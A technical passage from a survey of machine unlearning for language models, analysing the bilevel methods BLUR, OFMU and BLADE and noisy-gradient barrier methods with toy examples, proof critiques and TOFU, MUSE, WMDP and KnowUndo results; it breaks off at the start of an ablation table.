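The main objection to Block and colleagues' definition is that R is a choice, and real training may reach a different minimizer from the one R selects. Suppose a linear model with two weights has only one retained example, with input (1, 2) and target 2. The weights with the smallest sum of squares are (0.4, 0.8), which predict 1.2 on the forgotten input (1, 1). The weights with the smallest sum of absolute values are (0, 1), which predict 1. An optimizer that moves every weight by the same amount, as Adam roughly does in its first steps, goes from zero to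 (2/3, 2/3) and predicts 1.33. All three solutions fit the retained example perfectly, and the data give no reason to prefer one.

The starting weights also affect the prediction on the forgotten input. In the original example, gradient descent on the retained input from (0.5, 0.8) ends at (1, 0.8) and predicts 1.8 on the forgotten input instead of 1. Fine-tuning always starts from weights that already encode a lot of learned information. For unlearning to imitate repeating the fine-tuning without the forgotten examples, R should measure the distance from those starting weights instead of from zero, so the developer needs to have kept them.

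Training in several stages makes the target even harder to define. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) studies methods that use only gradients on the forget set, and shows that their results depend on the order of the model's training stages. When models went through the same stages in different orders, the accuracy they lost on GSM8K during unlearning varied by more than 20 per cent. No method that ignores the order can match retraining in every case. MinNorm-OG uses the retain set, so it falls outside that result, but it ignores the order too. A fixed R makes the problem well-posed by giving the same answer for every order, even though the order affects real models.

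Yang et al. (2025), in *MUSO*, instead assume that stochastic gradient descent, which trains on small random batches, produced the model. They prove that overparameterized linear models can then unlearn exactly by training on new labels for some of the data. In the two-weight example, the right new label for the forgotten input is 1. This label makes the old prediction wrong, so the loss gradients no longer vanish, and training from (1, 2) on both inputs leads to (1, 0). The right label is hard to know because it is what the retrained model would have predicted. For nonlinear networks, Yang et al. alternate between improving the labels and improving the model.

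How much the choice of minimizer matters depends on what the developer will do with the model. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that low-loss paths connect many unlearned models, but that models in the same low-loss region can differ substantially on measures of privacy. For open models, the ease of restoring the forgotten material also matters. Siddiqui et al. (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found that the distance between the original and unlearned weights helps predict how well a model resists attempts to restore the material by retraining. Stopping as soon as accuracy on the forget set reaches a target, as OrthoGrad does, tends to leave the weights close to where they started, so it may be a poor choice against an attacker who can fine-tune the model.

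## Forgetting first, in BLUR and OFMU

Choosing the simplest model that fits the retained data leaves the forget set out of the formula. BLUR, short for bi-level unlearning, puts it back at the lower level. Reisizadeh and colleagues look for the lowest retain loss among all the models with the lowest forget loss:

$$\min_\theta\; L_r(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'} L_f(\theta').$$

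Besides the legal and safety reasons for this order, they give one based on how training behaves. They trained Llama-2-7B on MUSE's news articles with a weighted sum of the NPO loss and the retain loss, and compared each step with the gradients of the two losses. The angle between the gradients was mostly greater than 90 degrees, so a small step that lowered one loss tended to raise the other. With every weight they tried from 0.5 to 2, some steps favoured forgetting and others retention, so a fixed weight doesn't keep forgetting first throughout training. This doesn't yet show a problem with the final model, because a weighted sum only has to balance the two goals at the end.

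Reisizadeh and colleagues also say that the opposite order did worse in their tests, but they give no figures. *BLADE* (2026) later adopted that order.

### The projected step

BLUR updates the weights by subtracting ηu, where η is the step size and

$$u=\gamma\nabla L_f+\nabla L_r-\frac{\nabla L_f^{\top}\nabla L_r}{\|\nabla L_f\|^2}\,\nabla L_f.$$

The last term removes the retain gradient's component along the forget gradient. The remainder is orthogonal to the forget gradient, so to first order it does not change the forget loss. The forget loss therefore falls by about ηγ‖∇L_f‖² at every step, whatever the retain gradient is.

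Suppose ∇L_f = (1, 0), ∇L_r = (−2, 1) and γ = 1. Adding the two gradients gives (−1, 1), and a step against that sum raises the forget loss. BLUR's direction is (1, 1), and a step against it lowers both the forget loss and the part of the retain loss that depends on the second weight.

If the retain gradient is (2, 1) instead, both goals move the first weight in the same direction. BLUR's direction is still (1, 1), because the formula removes helpful components as well as harmful ones. The dynamic barrier method of Cao and colleagues changes the upper-level gradient only when it doesn't lower G enough, so here it would use (2, 1) unchanged.

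In the one-weight example with the squared distance, this difference changes the answer. At θ = −1.5, the slope of F is −7 and the slope of G is −1, so increasing θ improves both objectives. With a single weight, all of F's gradient lies along G's, and BLUR discards it. The weight then moves slowly up to −1 and stays there, where F is 9, its worst value in the solution set. The dynamic barrier instead keeps reducing F across the interval until the weight is near 1. In a model with billions of weights, BLUR loses only one direction per step, and on the news articles the two gradients mostly conflicted anyway, so the flaw probably matters little in practice.

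The bilevel formula has no weight λ to tune, but the algorithm has a parameter γ that does need tuning. Dividing u by γ gives the forget gradient plus 1/γ times the projected retain gradient, so 1/γ acts as a weight on retention. As with λ, a suitable value depends on the scales of the losses. On WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues searched for γ between 0.5 and 1.5 with one pair of losses and between 0.001 and 0.002 with another.

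### What the theorem guarantees

The convergence result, Theorem 3.2, assumes that both gradients change at a bounded rate and that neither the losses nor their gradients ever exceed some constant C in size. Write K_f for the largest rate at which the forget gradient changes. After T steps,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla L_f(\theta_t)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2C}{T\eta\gamma}+\frac{K_f\,\eta\,(2+\gamma)^2C^2}{2\gamma}.$$

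The proof sums the decrease in the forget loss over all steps. Each step lowers this loss by at least ηγ‖∇L_f‖², apart from an error due to curvature, and the total decrease cannot exceed 2C. If η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so does the resulting bound on ‖∇L_f‖². A second inequality bounds the squared length of u, but this bound shrinks only in proportion to the fourth root of 1/T, so making it ten times smaller takes ten thousand times as many steps.

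The assumption of bounded losses excludes gradient ascent, whose loss falls without limit, and the standard retain loss, which grows without limit as the probability of a retained text goes to zero. But the proof needs the bounds only during the training run, so the theorem still covers a run that keeps the probabilities of the retained texts well above zero.

From these bounds, Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that in the limit BLUR satisfies

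$$\nabla L_r+\zeta\nabla L_f=0\quad\text{and}\quad\nabla L_f=0,\qquad \zeta=\gamma-\frac{\nabla L_f^{\top}\nabla L_r}{\|\nabla L_f\|^2}.$$

A finite ζ can satisfy both equations only if ∇L_r is also zero, so ζ grows when the two goals conflict. If the retain gradient has length 1 and points directly opposite a forget gradient of length 0.0001, balancing them requires a ζ of 10,000. The direction u can go to zero during such a run, but no finite ζ satisfies the equations in the limit.

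The version that Reisizadeh and colleagues published at EACL in March 2026 avoids the problem by requiring only that the squared lengths of ∇L_f and ∇L_r + ζ∇L_f stay below two tolerances. A large ζ can make this possible even when the goals conflict. This guarantee is still weaker than that of Cao and colleagues, who require a nonnegative multiplier. In the one-weight run that gets stuck at −1, both bounds hold even though ζ goes to minus infinity.

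### Results on three benchmarks

BLUR works with any pair of forget and retain losses. BLUR-NPO uses the NPO forget loss and the standard retain loss. The main baselines in the experiments are NPO with a weighted retain loss, and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for text length instead.

On TOFU, forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, so a value near 1 means the test detects no difference between them. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B after unlearning 5 or 10 per cent of the authors.

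| Method | Forget quality, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 5% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| NPO | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| SimNPO | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

BLUR-NPO forgot much better than the other methods and kept more utility than NPO, though less than SimNPO.

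On MUSE's news articles, the original Llama-2-7B scored 63.9 on questions about the forget set and 55.2 on questions about the retain set. After unlearning with BLUR-NPO, the scores were 29.0 and 46.7; with NPO, they were 43.9 and 37.5. BLUR-NPO scored higher on the retain questions than any other unlearning method tested, for both the news articles and the Harry Potter books. As intended, verbatim recall of the articles dropped to zero first during training, and knowledge of the retain set then recovered gradually.

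BLUR-NPO did badly on privacy, scoring 109.5 on a scale where 0 means that a model leaks no more about its training data than the retrained one. A large positive score means that the forgotten articles can be identified by their unusually high loss. NPO scored 109.4, and the original model scored −99.8, which is about as bad in the other direction. BLUR-NPO also forgot more than the retrained model, which still scored 20.8 on verbatim recall and 33.1 on the forget questions because of what it had learned from other data. This is to be expected when the lower-level objective always favors a higher loss on the forgotten text. It is a fault when handling a deletion request, but not when removing hazardous knowledge.

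For hazardous knowledge, Reisizadeh and colleagues also built BLUR-RMU. RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, is the method that Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark. It works on a model's activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces for a text. On the forget set it pushes them towards a fixed random vector, and on the retain set it keeps them close to the original model's. Writing M(x; θ) for the activations on a text x, v for the random vector and c for its scale, the two losses are averages of

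$$\|M(x;\theta)-c\,v\|^2\ \text{(forget)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|M(x;\theta)-M(x;\theta_0)\|^2\ \text{(retain)}.$$

The next table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy in per cent. MMLU is a general multiple-choice test, and guessing would give 25 per cent in every column.

| Method | MMLU | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 | 63.7 | 44.0 |
| NPO | 40.0 | 42.5 | 28.3 |
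| BLUR-NPO | 48.4 | 27.6 | 26.5 |
| SimNPO | 47.1 | 41.6 | 32.2 |
| RMU | 57.1 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| BLUR-RMU | 57.0 | 26.9 | 26.6 |

Both versions of BLUR reduced accuracy on hazardous questions to near the level of guessing. BLUR-NPO also lost 9.7 points on MMLU, nearly a third of the original model's margin over guessing. BLUR-RMU lost only 1.1 points on MMLU and forgot more than RMU in both hazardous subjects.

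It is hard to say how much of this is due to the bilevel formulation. Reisizadeh and colleagues tuned BLUR's settings by grid search, but took the settings of most other methods from earlier papers. On the news articles, BLUR-NPO used a learning rate 2.5 times NPO's, and in their own ablation it didn't work well at the lower rate. On WMDP, BLUR-RMU is very close to RMU. Multiplying its step size of 0.04 by its γ of 0.00125 gives 0.00005, which is RMU's step size. With plain gradient steps, BLUR-RMU therefore weights the retain gradient by 800 and projects it, while RMU weights it by 1,200 without projecting it. A fairer test would compare the two at the same weight.

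When these benchmarks score a model's own answers, they almost always score only the most likely one. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) instead drew many answers at random from the model's probabilities, which is how deployed chatbots usually produce their answers, and scored the most revealing one. Leakage rose steeply with the number of answers on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, for almost every method. This is unsurprising, because a model that gives the forgotten answer only 2 per cent of the time has a 73 per cent chance of giving it at least once in 64 attempts. In one example, the question was which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. BLUR-NPO's most likely answer was an irrelevant prayer, but the most revealing of 64 samples contained the right number, 669. The retrained model's most revealing sample did too, although that model had never seen the article, so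 a single hit of this kind doesn't prove that the knowledge survived unlearning. The general trend is more worrying for WMDP, where an attacker may need only one correct answer.

### Forget losses that never reach their minimum

The lower level of BLUR requires a model with the lowest possible forget loss, but for two of the usual losses such a model may not exist. An example is a model with one weight θ that gives the answer to be forgotten with probability π = 1/(1 + e^θ). Its original weight is −5, so it almost always gives that answer. The table shows both losses as θ increases, with NPO's constant β set to 1.

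| θ | Probability of the forgotten answer | Gradient-ascent loss | NPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | −0.007 | 1.386 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | −5.0 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | −10.0 | 0.00009 |

The gradient-ascent loss has no lower bound. The NPO loss is bounded below by 0 but would reach 0 only if the probability were exactly zero, and the softmax gives every continuation a positive probability when the weights are finite. The same is true of SimNPO. If a model can keep lowering the probability of all the forget texts, as large networks presumably can, the lower-level problem has no minimizers, so BLUR-NPO's bilevel problem has no solution.

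Whether this matters depends on how far the two goals conflict. If a second weight controls everything the model should keep, the developer can set that weight correctly and stop at θ = 10 or θ = 20 with no loss of quality. The missing solution is then a technicality. But suppose the same θ also sets the probability of an answer that the model should keep. The retain loss is then the gradient-ascent loss with its sign reversed, about 5 at θ = 5 and about 10 at θ = 10. Lowering the NPO loss from 0.013 to 0.00009 achieves almost nothing further, since the model has already forgotten the answer for most purposes, yet it doubles the retain loss. Strict priority for forgetting demands this exchange again and again, without end. In a real run the learning rate and the number of steps decide when it stops. (For BLUR on MUSE, Reisizadeh and colleagues also picked the best model from the run.)

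Allowing a tolerance solves the problem. For example, if the NPO loss only has to be at most 0.02, every θ above about 4.6 qualifies, and the retain loss has a minimum among these values.

Theorem 3.2 can be satisfied even when the minimum is missing. The slope of the NPO loss goes to zero as θ grows, so a run in which θ drifts towards infinity satisfies the theorem just as well as one that settles at a solution.

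RMU's forget loss, by contrast, is a squared distance, which can reach zero at finite weights. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight w, and the target is 6.5, then w = 6.5/x meets the target exactly. In a large network, many settings of the weights can produce the same activations, and the layers above the chosen one don't affect the forget loss. RMU can therefore give the lower level a large solution set for the upper level to choose from, which is the situation the bilevel formulation describes.

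BLUR-RMU scored 57.0 on MMLU and BLUR-NPO scored 48.4, which fits this account but doesn't prove it. RMU also scored higher than NPO without any bilevel problem, 57.1 against 40.0, when both were trained as weighted sums. RMU also protects retained knowledge differently, by matching activations instead of fitting text. One could isolate the effect of an attained minimum by replacing only the NPO loss with its excess over a small threshold, which finite weights can bring to zero.

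### OFMU and the squared gradient

Asif and Amiri (2025), in *OFMU*, also put forgetting first, but they enforce it with a penalty. Let ℓ_f be the standard prediction loss on the forget set, so a higher ℓ_f means more forgetting. Their inner problem is to maximize ℓ_f while keeping its gradient from pointing the same way as the retain gradient. In the notation used here, with the sign reversed to make it a minimization, the lower-level objective is

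$$G(\theta)=-\ell_f(\theta)+\beta\cos\!\big(\nabla\ell_f(\theta),\nabla L_r(\theta)\big),$$

where the cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. The reason for the second term is that if both losses rise in the same direction, raising one damages the other. At a minimum of G its gradient is zero, so Asif and Amiri replace the constraint by a penalty on the squared gradient:

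$$\min_\theta\; L_r(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla G(\theta)\|^2.$$

The algorithm has two loops.

1. Starting from the current weights, take T gradient steps that lower G, and so mainly raise ℓ_f. Asif and Amiri suggest five or ten.
2. From the weights that result, take one step that lowers the penalized objective, by subtracting η_out(∇L_r + 2ρ∇²G∇G). Here η_out is the step size of the outer loop. The Hessian ∇²G appears only multiplied by a vector, which keeps the step affordable.
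3. Increase ρ and return to the first step.

### A zero gradient at the wrong place

As with gradient ascent, this lower level has no minimum, because ℓ_f can rise without limit and the cosine term cannot offset the rise. The penalty is lowest where the gradient is zero, and the original model may be the easiest such point to find. If β = 0 and the original model fits both the retain set and the forget set exactly, its retain loss is at the minimum and its gradient on the forget set is zero, so the penalty vanishes. The original model therefore minimizes OFMU's penalized objective for every ρ without having forgotten anything.

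The two-weight linear model from the discussion of interpolation makes this concrete. With a retained target of 1 and a forgotten target of 3, the penalized objective is

$$(a-1)^2+8\rho\,(a+b-3)^2.$$

The original weights (1, 2) are its only minimizer. The retrained weights (1, 0) are the desired answer, but they score 32ρ, which rises as the penalty grows.

With a language model's standard loss, no finite weights fit the data exactly, but the penalty still pushes the model toward remembering. In the one-weight model, the penalty is lowest for perfect memory. The squared slope of ℓ_f is 0.00004 at θ = −5, where the model knows the answer, and 0.99 at θ = 5, where it has forgotten it. Asif and Amiri prove that as ρ goes to infinity, any limit of the minimizers has a zero gradient, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a zero gradient doesn't distinguish the best fit from the worst.

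Asif and Amiri acknowledge that a stationary point may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle, but reply that the inner loop climbs ℓ_f, which biases the search towards its local maxima. This is a reasonable defence, but it means the forgetting comes from the inner steps and not from the objective they are supposed to solve. In the two-weight example, five inner steps of size 0.1 multiply the error on the forgotten input by about 5.4. An outer step of size 0.01 then multiplies it by roughly 1 − 0.32ρ. With ρ = 1, the error grows about 3.7-fold per round and the model forgets. With ρ = 3, it shrinks to about a fifth per round and the model relearns the example. Since the algorithm keeps increasing ρ, it may pass from the first case to the second during a run. If the original model's fit is exact, the inner loop cannot start, because its gradient is zero.

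The experiments are consistent with this. On the image collection CIFAR-10, more inner steps produced more forgetting, and the largest penalty tested, ρ = 1, reduced that gain. In an ablation on TOFU, removing the penalty but keeping the two loops lowered forget quality from 0.38 to 0.33 and left utility at 0.54, so the inner steps accounted for most of the forget quality. The small difference is hard to interpret because the main results give a forget quality of 0.13, not 0.38, for the same method, model and share of forgotten authors.

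A positive β removes the exact counterexample, because the cosine term changes the gradient of G and is undefined where either gradient is zero. A zero gradient is still ambiguous, however.

The convergence proofs don't settle the matter either. The result for the inner loop assumes that the objective being maximized is convex, but a convex function that isn't constant has no maximum over all weights. The proof instead uses the inequality for concave functions. For the nonconvex case, the main text states that the gradient of the penalized objective becomes small, up to an error due to noise, but the derivation ends with a bound that contains the term 2M², where M is the largest length of the retain gradient. This term doesn't shrink with more steps. The argument also counts the progress of the outer steps without subtracting what the inner loops undo.

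### OFMU's benchmark numbers

OFMU, which Asif and Amiri presented at ICLR in 2026, has its strongest results on utility. The table shows results on TOFU when the model must forget a tenth of the authors.

| Model | Method | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | NPO | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Llama-2-7B | OFMU | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | NPO | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | OFMU | 0.43 | 0.60 |

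OFMU's utility equals or slightly exceeds the retrained model's in both cases. BLUR-NPO had a forget quality of 0.91 and a utility of 0.55 on the smaller model, which suggests that it forgets more and OFMU retains more. This comparison is only rough, because the two sets of experiments gave different scores for NPO itself.

On CIFAR-10, Asif and Amiri first used OFMU to make a classifier forget one whole class. The classifier then misclassified 81.8 per cent of that class, compared with 100 per cent for a retrained network and 89.5 per cent for a slower method based on influence functions. Its test accuracy was 86.8 per cent, five points below retraining. When the task was to forget a random tenth of the images, the classifier misclassified 7.8 per cent of them after OFMU, close to the 6.8 per cent after retraining. However, an attack designed to recognize training images classified 16.1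 per cent of the forgotten images as unseen after retraining, but only 3.5 per cent after OFMU and 5.6 per cent after simple fine-tuning on the retained images.

The WMDP results are not evidence that OFMU causes forgetting. Lower accuracy on the benchmark's hazardous questions is meant to indicate better unlearning, but Asif and Amiri treat higher accuracy as better in all columns, including the hazardous ones. They report 73.0 per cent for OFMU in biology and 70.2 per cent in cybersecurity, both higher than the 63.7 and 44.0 per cent that Reisizadeh and colleagues measured for the same model, Zephyr-7B, before any unlearning.

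### When the gradients are noisy

The theorem for BLUR assumes exact gradients, but the experiments used estimates from batches of 32 examples, or 4 on WMDP. Noise in these estimates weakens the projection. If the noise in the forget gradient is three times as long as the gradient itself and unrelated to it, projecting along the noisy estimate removes only about a tenth of the harmful component of the retain gradient, so BLUR behaves much like a weighted sum.

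In July 2026, Ahmadi and colleagues analysed the same difficulty for the dynamic barrier method. Its multiplier contains the ratio ∇F^⊤∇G/‖∇G‖², which can become very large when ∇G is small. With mini-batches, the same noisy estimate of ∇G enters both the numerator and the denominator, so their errors don't average out.

Suppose the slope of F is −1, the slope of G is 0.01 and the barrier constant β is 1. The exact multiplier is 101 and the direction d is 0.01, which gives a small step that lowers G. Now suppose the estimated slope of G is either 0.03 or −0.01 with equal probability, which is correct on average. The first estimate gives a multiplier of about 34 and a direction of 0.03. The second gives a multiplier of 0 and a direction of −1, because F and G seem to agree. The average direction is about −0.49, so on average the method takes a much larger step, and that step raises G, the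 lower-level objective.

SDBPG, the first of their three methods, adds a small positive number κ to the denominator:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\beta-\frac{\nabla F^{\top}\nabla G}{\|\nabla G\|^2+\kappa}\right\}.$$

With κ = 0.001 in the example, the direction averages −0.75 with noisy slopes and is −0.90 with exact ones, so noise now distorts it much less. But the exact direction has also changed from 0.01, and it now mostly follows F. Wherever the squared gradient of G is well below κ, the lower level has little effect on the direction. The perturbation therefore works rather like a tolerance on the gradient instead of the loss. In the theory, κ shrinks as the planned number of steps grows.

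The guarantee for SDBPG also requires that training seldom enter a "bad region" where ∇G is small and the two gradients conflict. When the method detects this region, it sets the multiplier to zero and follows the upper level alone, so in unlearning, forgetting temporarily loses its priority. The requirement is awkward because a solution where the two goals conflict lies at the edge of this region, and training would have to settle near such a solution while rarely getting too close. The perturbation can produce this behaviour, but a developer cannot confirm in advance that it will.

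PR-SDBPG, the second method, doesn't need the assumption. It turns the barrier into a penalty with weight μ, which changes the multiplier to

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\mu\big(\beta(\|\nabla G\|^2+\kappa)-\nabla F^{\top}\nabla G\big)}{(1+\mu)\|\nabla G\|^2+\kappa}\right\}.$$

The denominator never falls below κ, so the multiplier stays bounded for fixed settings. But the theorem sets β in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the desired accuracy, so higher accuracy still requires a larger multiplier, as we would expect when no finite multiplier exists at the exact solution. The third method, VR-PR-SDBPG, reduces the noise by using information from earlier batches.

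The next table shows how the required number of sampled gradients grows as ε shrinks, where ε bounds the squared lengths of both ∇G and d.

| Method | Extra condition | Samples for F | Samples for G |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDBPG | few visits to the bad region | ε^(−2/δ), at best ε⁻⁴ | ε^(−3/δ), at best ε⁻⁶ |
| PR-SDBPG | none | ε⁻⁸ | ε⁻¹⁰ |
| VR-PR-SDBPG | gradients on single examples change smoothly on average | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁸ |

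δ lies between 0 and ½ and is larger when visits to the bad region are rarer. To make the gradients ten times smaller, ε must be a hundred times smaller. In the best case for SDBPG, that multiplies the bound by a hundred million for F and by a trillion for G. These were the first guarantees of their kind for noisy gradients when neither level is convex, but they are far from describing a practical training run. For 1,500 steps, the SDBPG theorem requires batches of 1,500 retain examples and 2.25 million forget examples. Ahmadi and colleagues ran their TOFU experiment for 1,500 steps with batches of four retain and four forget examples, drawing the latter from a set of 200.

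That experiment and a similar one on MUSE's news questions used the NPO loss, and the three noisy methods needed fewer samples than a version with large or full batches. The plots show the average squared lengths of the forget gradient and of the update direction, which measure stationarity. They don't show forget quality, recall or utility. In the one-weight model, the slope of the NPO loss is 0.007 in size at the start, when the model knows the answer, and 0.013 at θ = 5, when the probability of that answer is below 1 per cent. The model would therefore look worse on the plotted measure after forgetting the answer than before.

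## Retention first, in BLADE

*BLADE*, which Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee published in August 2026, reverses the order used in BLUR and OFMU. It puts retention in the inner loop and forgetting in the outer loop, under a limit on the retain loss. It does this because an inner loop takes several steps for every outer one. If those steps were all forgetting steps, which push a model away from what it has learned, a single outer step might be unable to repair the damage.

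### The algorithm step by step

BLADE freezes the original weights and trains only low-rank adapters, which can change each large weight matrix in a few directions (8 or 16 in the experiments). In a seven-billion-parameter model, about 0.2 per cent of the weights are trainable. Switching the adapters off restores the original model, including the material it was trained to forget, so a developer has to merge the adapters into the weights before releasing them.

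Before training, BLADE sets the limit ε to a multiple of the model's average retain loss. It then repeats four steps.

1. Take K = 3 plain gradient steps that lower the retain loss.
2. Measure the forget loss on a forget batch and the retain loss on a fresh retain batch. Write r = L_r − ε for the amount by which the retain loss exceeds the limit.
3. Take one step with the Adam optimizer to lower the augmented Lagrangian,

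$$L_f+\lambda r+\frac{\rho}{2}\max(0,r)^2.$$

4. If r is positive, add ρr to the multiplier λ. Otherwise subtract a tenth of ρ|r|.

The multiplier λ starts at 1. With ρ at 0.1, an excess of 0.5 raises λ by 0.05, while 0.5 of slack lowers it by only 0.005. If excess and slack are equally large, λ holds steady when one batch in eleven breaks the limit, compared with one in two if the rates were equal. The slow decline therefore gives retention a safety margin.

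Toufikuzzaman and colleagues write that the model is never penalized for a retain loss below the limit, but this is true only of the squared term. The λr term keeps pushing the retain loss down while λ is positive. The printed update rule for λ also has no floor at zero, so with a steady slack of 1, λ would become negative after a hundred steps. The outer step would then reward a higher retain loss, unless the code prevents this.

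The limit on the retain loss is 0.85 times its starting value on TOFU and 3.2 times on the other two benchmarks. On TOFU, the model must therefore improve on the retain set, so a model that starts with a loss of 0.5 has to reach 0.425. On the other two benchmarks, the same model's loss can rise to 1.6, which lowers the typical probability of the right token from 61 to 20 per cent.

### A forget loss that can reach zero

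BLADE measures forgetting by the model's uncertainty. The entropy H(p) = −Σ p log p of its prediction is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and log V when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Clamped entropy penalizes each token of the forget text only while the entropy is below a fraction τ of that maximum:

$$\ell_t=\max\big(0,\;\tau\log V-H(p_t)\big).$$

With τ = 0.7 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the threshold is about 7.3, the entropy of a uniform choice among 1,400 tokens. Once a prediction's entropy reaches this threshold, its loss and gradient are exactly zero.

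Finite weights can attain this minimum. Setting the output layer of the network to zero makes all tokens equally likely after any text, so every term of the loss is zero. That would ruin the model, but it proves that a minimizer exists, whereas the NPO loss reaches zero only if a probability does. The loss is also zero over a whole region of predictions. If every forget token is well inside this region, small changes to the weights leave the forget loss at zero, and the retain loss alone decides where they go. (BLADE's adapters don't touch the output layer, so whether they can reach zero on a particular forget set is an empirical matter.)

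BLUR's formulation requires these properties of its lower-level objective, so clamped entropy would probably suit it better than NPO does. BLADE uses clamped entropy at the outer level. Its lower-level objective is the standard retain loss, which normally has no attained minimum because it keeps falling as the probability of the retained text approaches one.

Entropy's weakness is that it doesn't depend on which token is correct. If the model gives the forgotten token a probability of 36 per cent and spreads the rest evenly over the vocabulary, the entropy is just above the threshold and the loss is zero, even though the forgotten token is still by far the most likely. The low recall in the experiments shows that training usually went further, though the loss doesn't require it.

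### The equation and what runs

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues state the problem as

$$\min_\theta\; L_f(\theta^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_r(\theta^*)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \theta^*\approx\arg\min_{\theta'}L_r(\theta').$$

The outer problem minimizes over θ, but θ has no effect because the inner problem determines θ* without it. A more generous reading is that the outer level chooses θ* from among the minimizers of the retain loss. The forgetting objective can then only choose between models with the same retain loss, so either all of them satisfy the limit or none does.

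Suppose a model has one weight θ, with retain loss L_r = θ² and L_f = (θ−1)². The original model, θ = 0, is the only minimizer of the retain loss, so solving the inner problem exactly returns that model unchanged for every ε. Without the inner minimization, the problem with ε = 0.25 has the more useful solution θ = 0.5.

BLADE can forget only because its three gradient steps fall far short of solving the inner problem exactly. The algorithm alternates between repairing retention and solving a single-level problem, which is to minimize the forget loss while keeping the retain loss below a limit. Entesari and colleagues pose the same constrained problem for their algorithm, primal-dual unlearning (PDU).

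The repair steps may contribute very little. On MUSE, the inner learning rate is 0.0002 and the outer one is 0.00003, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues conclude that repair is faster than forgetting. But the two rates belong to different optimizers. The inner repair steps are plain gradient steps, so each one changes the weights by the learning rate times the gradient. If the paper's cap of 1 on the gradient's length applies to these steps, three of them move the weights a total distance of at most 0.0006. The outer forgetting steps use Adam, which rescales the gradient and can move every weight by roughly the learning rate. Across some 14 million adapter weights, one such step covers a distance of about 0.1.

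### Three benchmarks

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues summarize each benchmark by a harmonic mean, which is low whenever any of its parts is low. On TOFU, the parts are utility, one minus the probability of the forgotten answers, and one minus the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones. For each unlearning method, the table gives this score for forgetting 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the authors, averaged over five runs.

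| Method | Llama-3.2-1B: 1% | 5% | 10% | Llama-3.2-3B: 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLUR-NPO | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| PDU | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| BLADE | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Retrained model | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

BLADE leads on the smaller model and roughly ties with PDU on the larger one. Both methods beat the retrained model, so the composite score rewards more forgetting than retraining would produce. After forgetting a tenth of the authors with BLADE, the smaller model gives the forgotten answers a probability of 0.9 per cent, against 11.6 per cent for the retrained model, and it sometimes answers questions about those authors with strings of meaningless tokens. As with BLUR-NPO, this visible over-forgetting is a fault for deletion requests. It would matter less for hazardous knowledge,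 but BLADE has no results on WMDP, and the paper lists the removal of a whole domain, such as unsafe biology, as untested.

The MUSE results show more of the trade-off. For each corpus, the first two columns give scores in per cent on questions about the forget and retain sets. The composite also includes verbatim recall.

| Method | Books: forget | Retain | Composite | News: forget | Retain | Composite |
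|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLUR-NPO | 17.5 | 54.7 | 0.74 | 30.2 | 27.4 | 0.48 |
| PDU | 13.9 | 37.2 | 0.60 | 52.5 | 50.8 | 0.58 |
| BLADE | 8.9 | 63.8 | 0.82 | 54.5 | 49.0 | 0.54 |
| Retrained model | 30.3 | 68.7 | 0.74 | 32.4 | 55.2 | 0.66 |

On the Harry Potter books, BLADE both forgot and retained more than the other methods. On the news articles it forgot little, and its score on the forget questions stayed close to the original model's score of about 64 per cent. BLUR-NPO forgot far more of the news articles but lost half of the knowledge it was meant to retain. Much of that loss must come from the settings rather than the order of the goals, because Reisizadeh and colleagues reached 46.7 per cent on the retain questions with the same method and almost the same amount of forgetting. The news articles are hard for every method, perhaps because the forget and retain sets come from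 the same BBC coverage. The two sets have almost identical word frequencies (a cosine similarity of 0.96, against 0.39 for the books).

KnowUndo starts from a chat model fine-tuned on copyrighted or private text. BLADE had the best composite scores, 0.48 on the copyrighted text and 0.61 on the private text. The runners-up scored 0.46 and 0.55, and the model scored 0.46 and 0.45 before any unlearning. The private text is the more informative test, because BLADE cut recall there by 81 per cent and kept 87 per cent of the retain score.

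BLADE's clearest advantage over PDU is stability. On the news articles, its composite score stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 with forget sets up to four times as large and across four successive requests. PDU's score fell to 0.005 on the largest forget set and to 0.02 after the second request. Neither method resists an attacker who can fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning for one pass over the forgotten TOFU data reduced BLADE's composite score by 69 per cent on average and PDU's by 61 per cent.

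### Which parts matter

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also changed one part of BLADE at a time and ran each version once on the Harry Potter books.

| Version | Forget questions | Verbatim recall | Retain questions | Composite |
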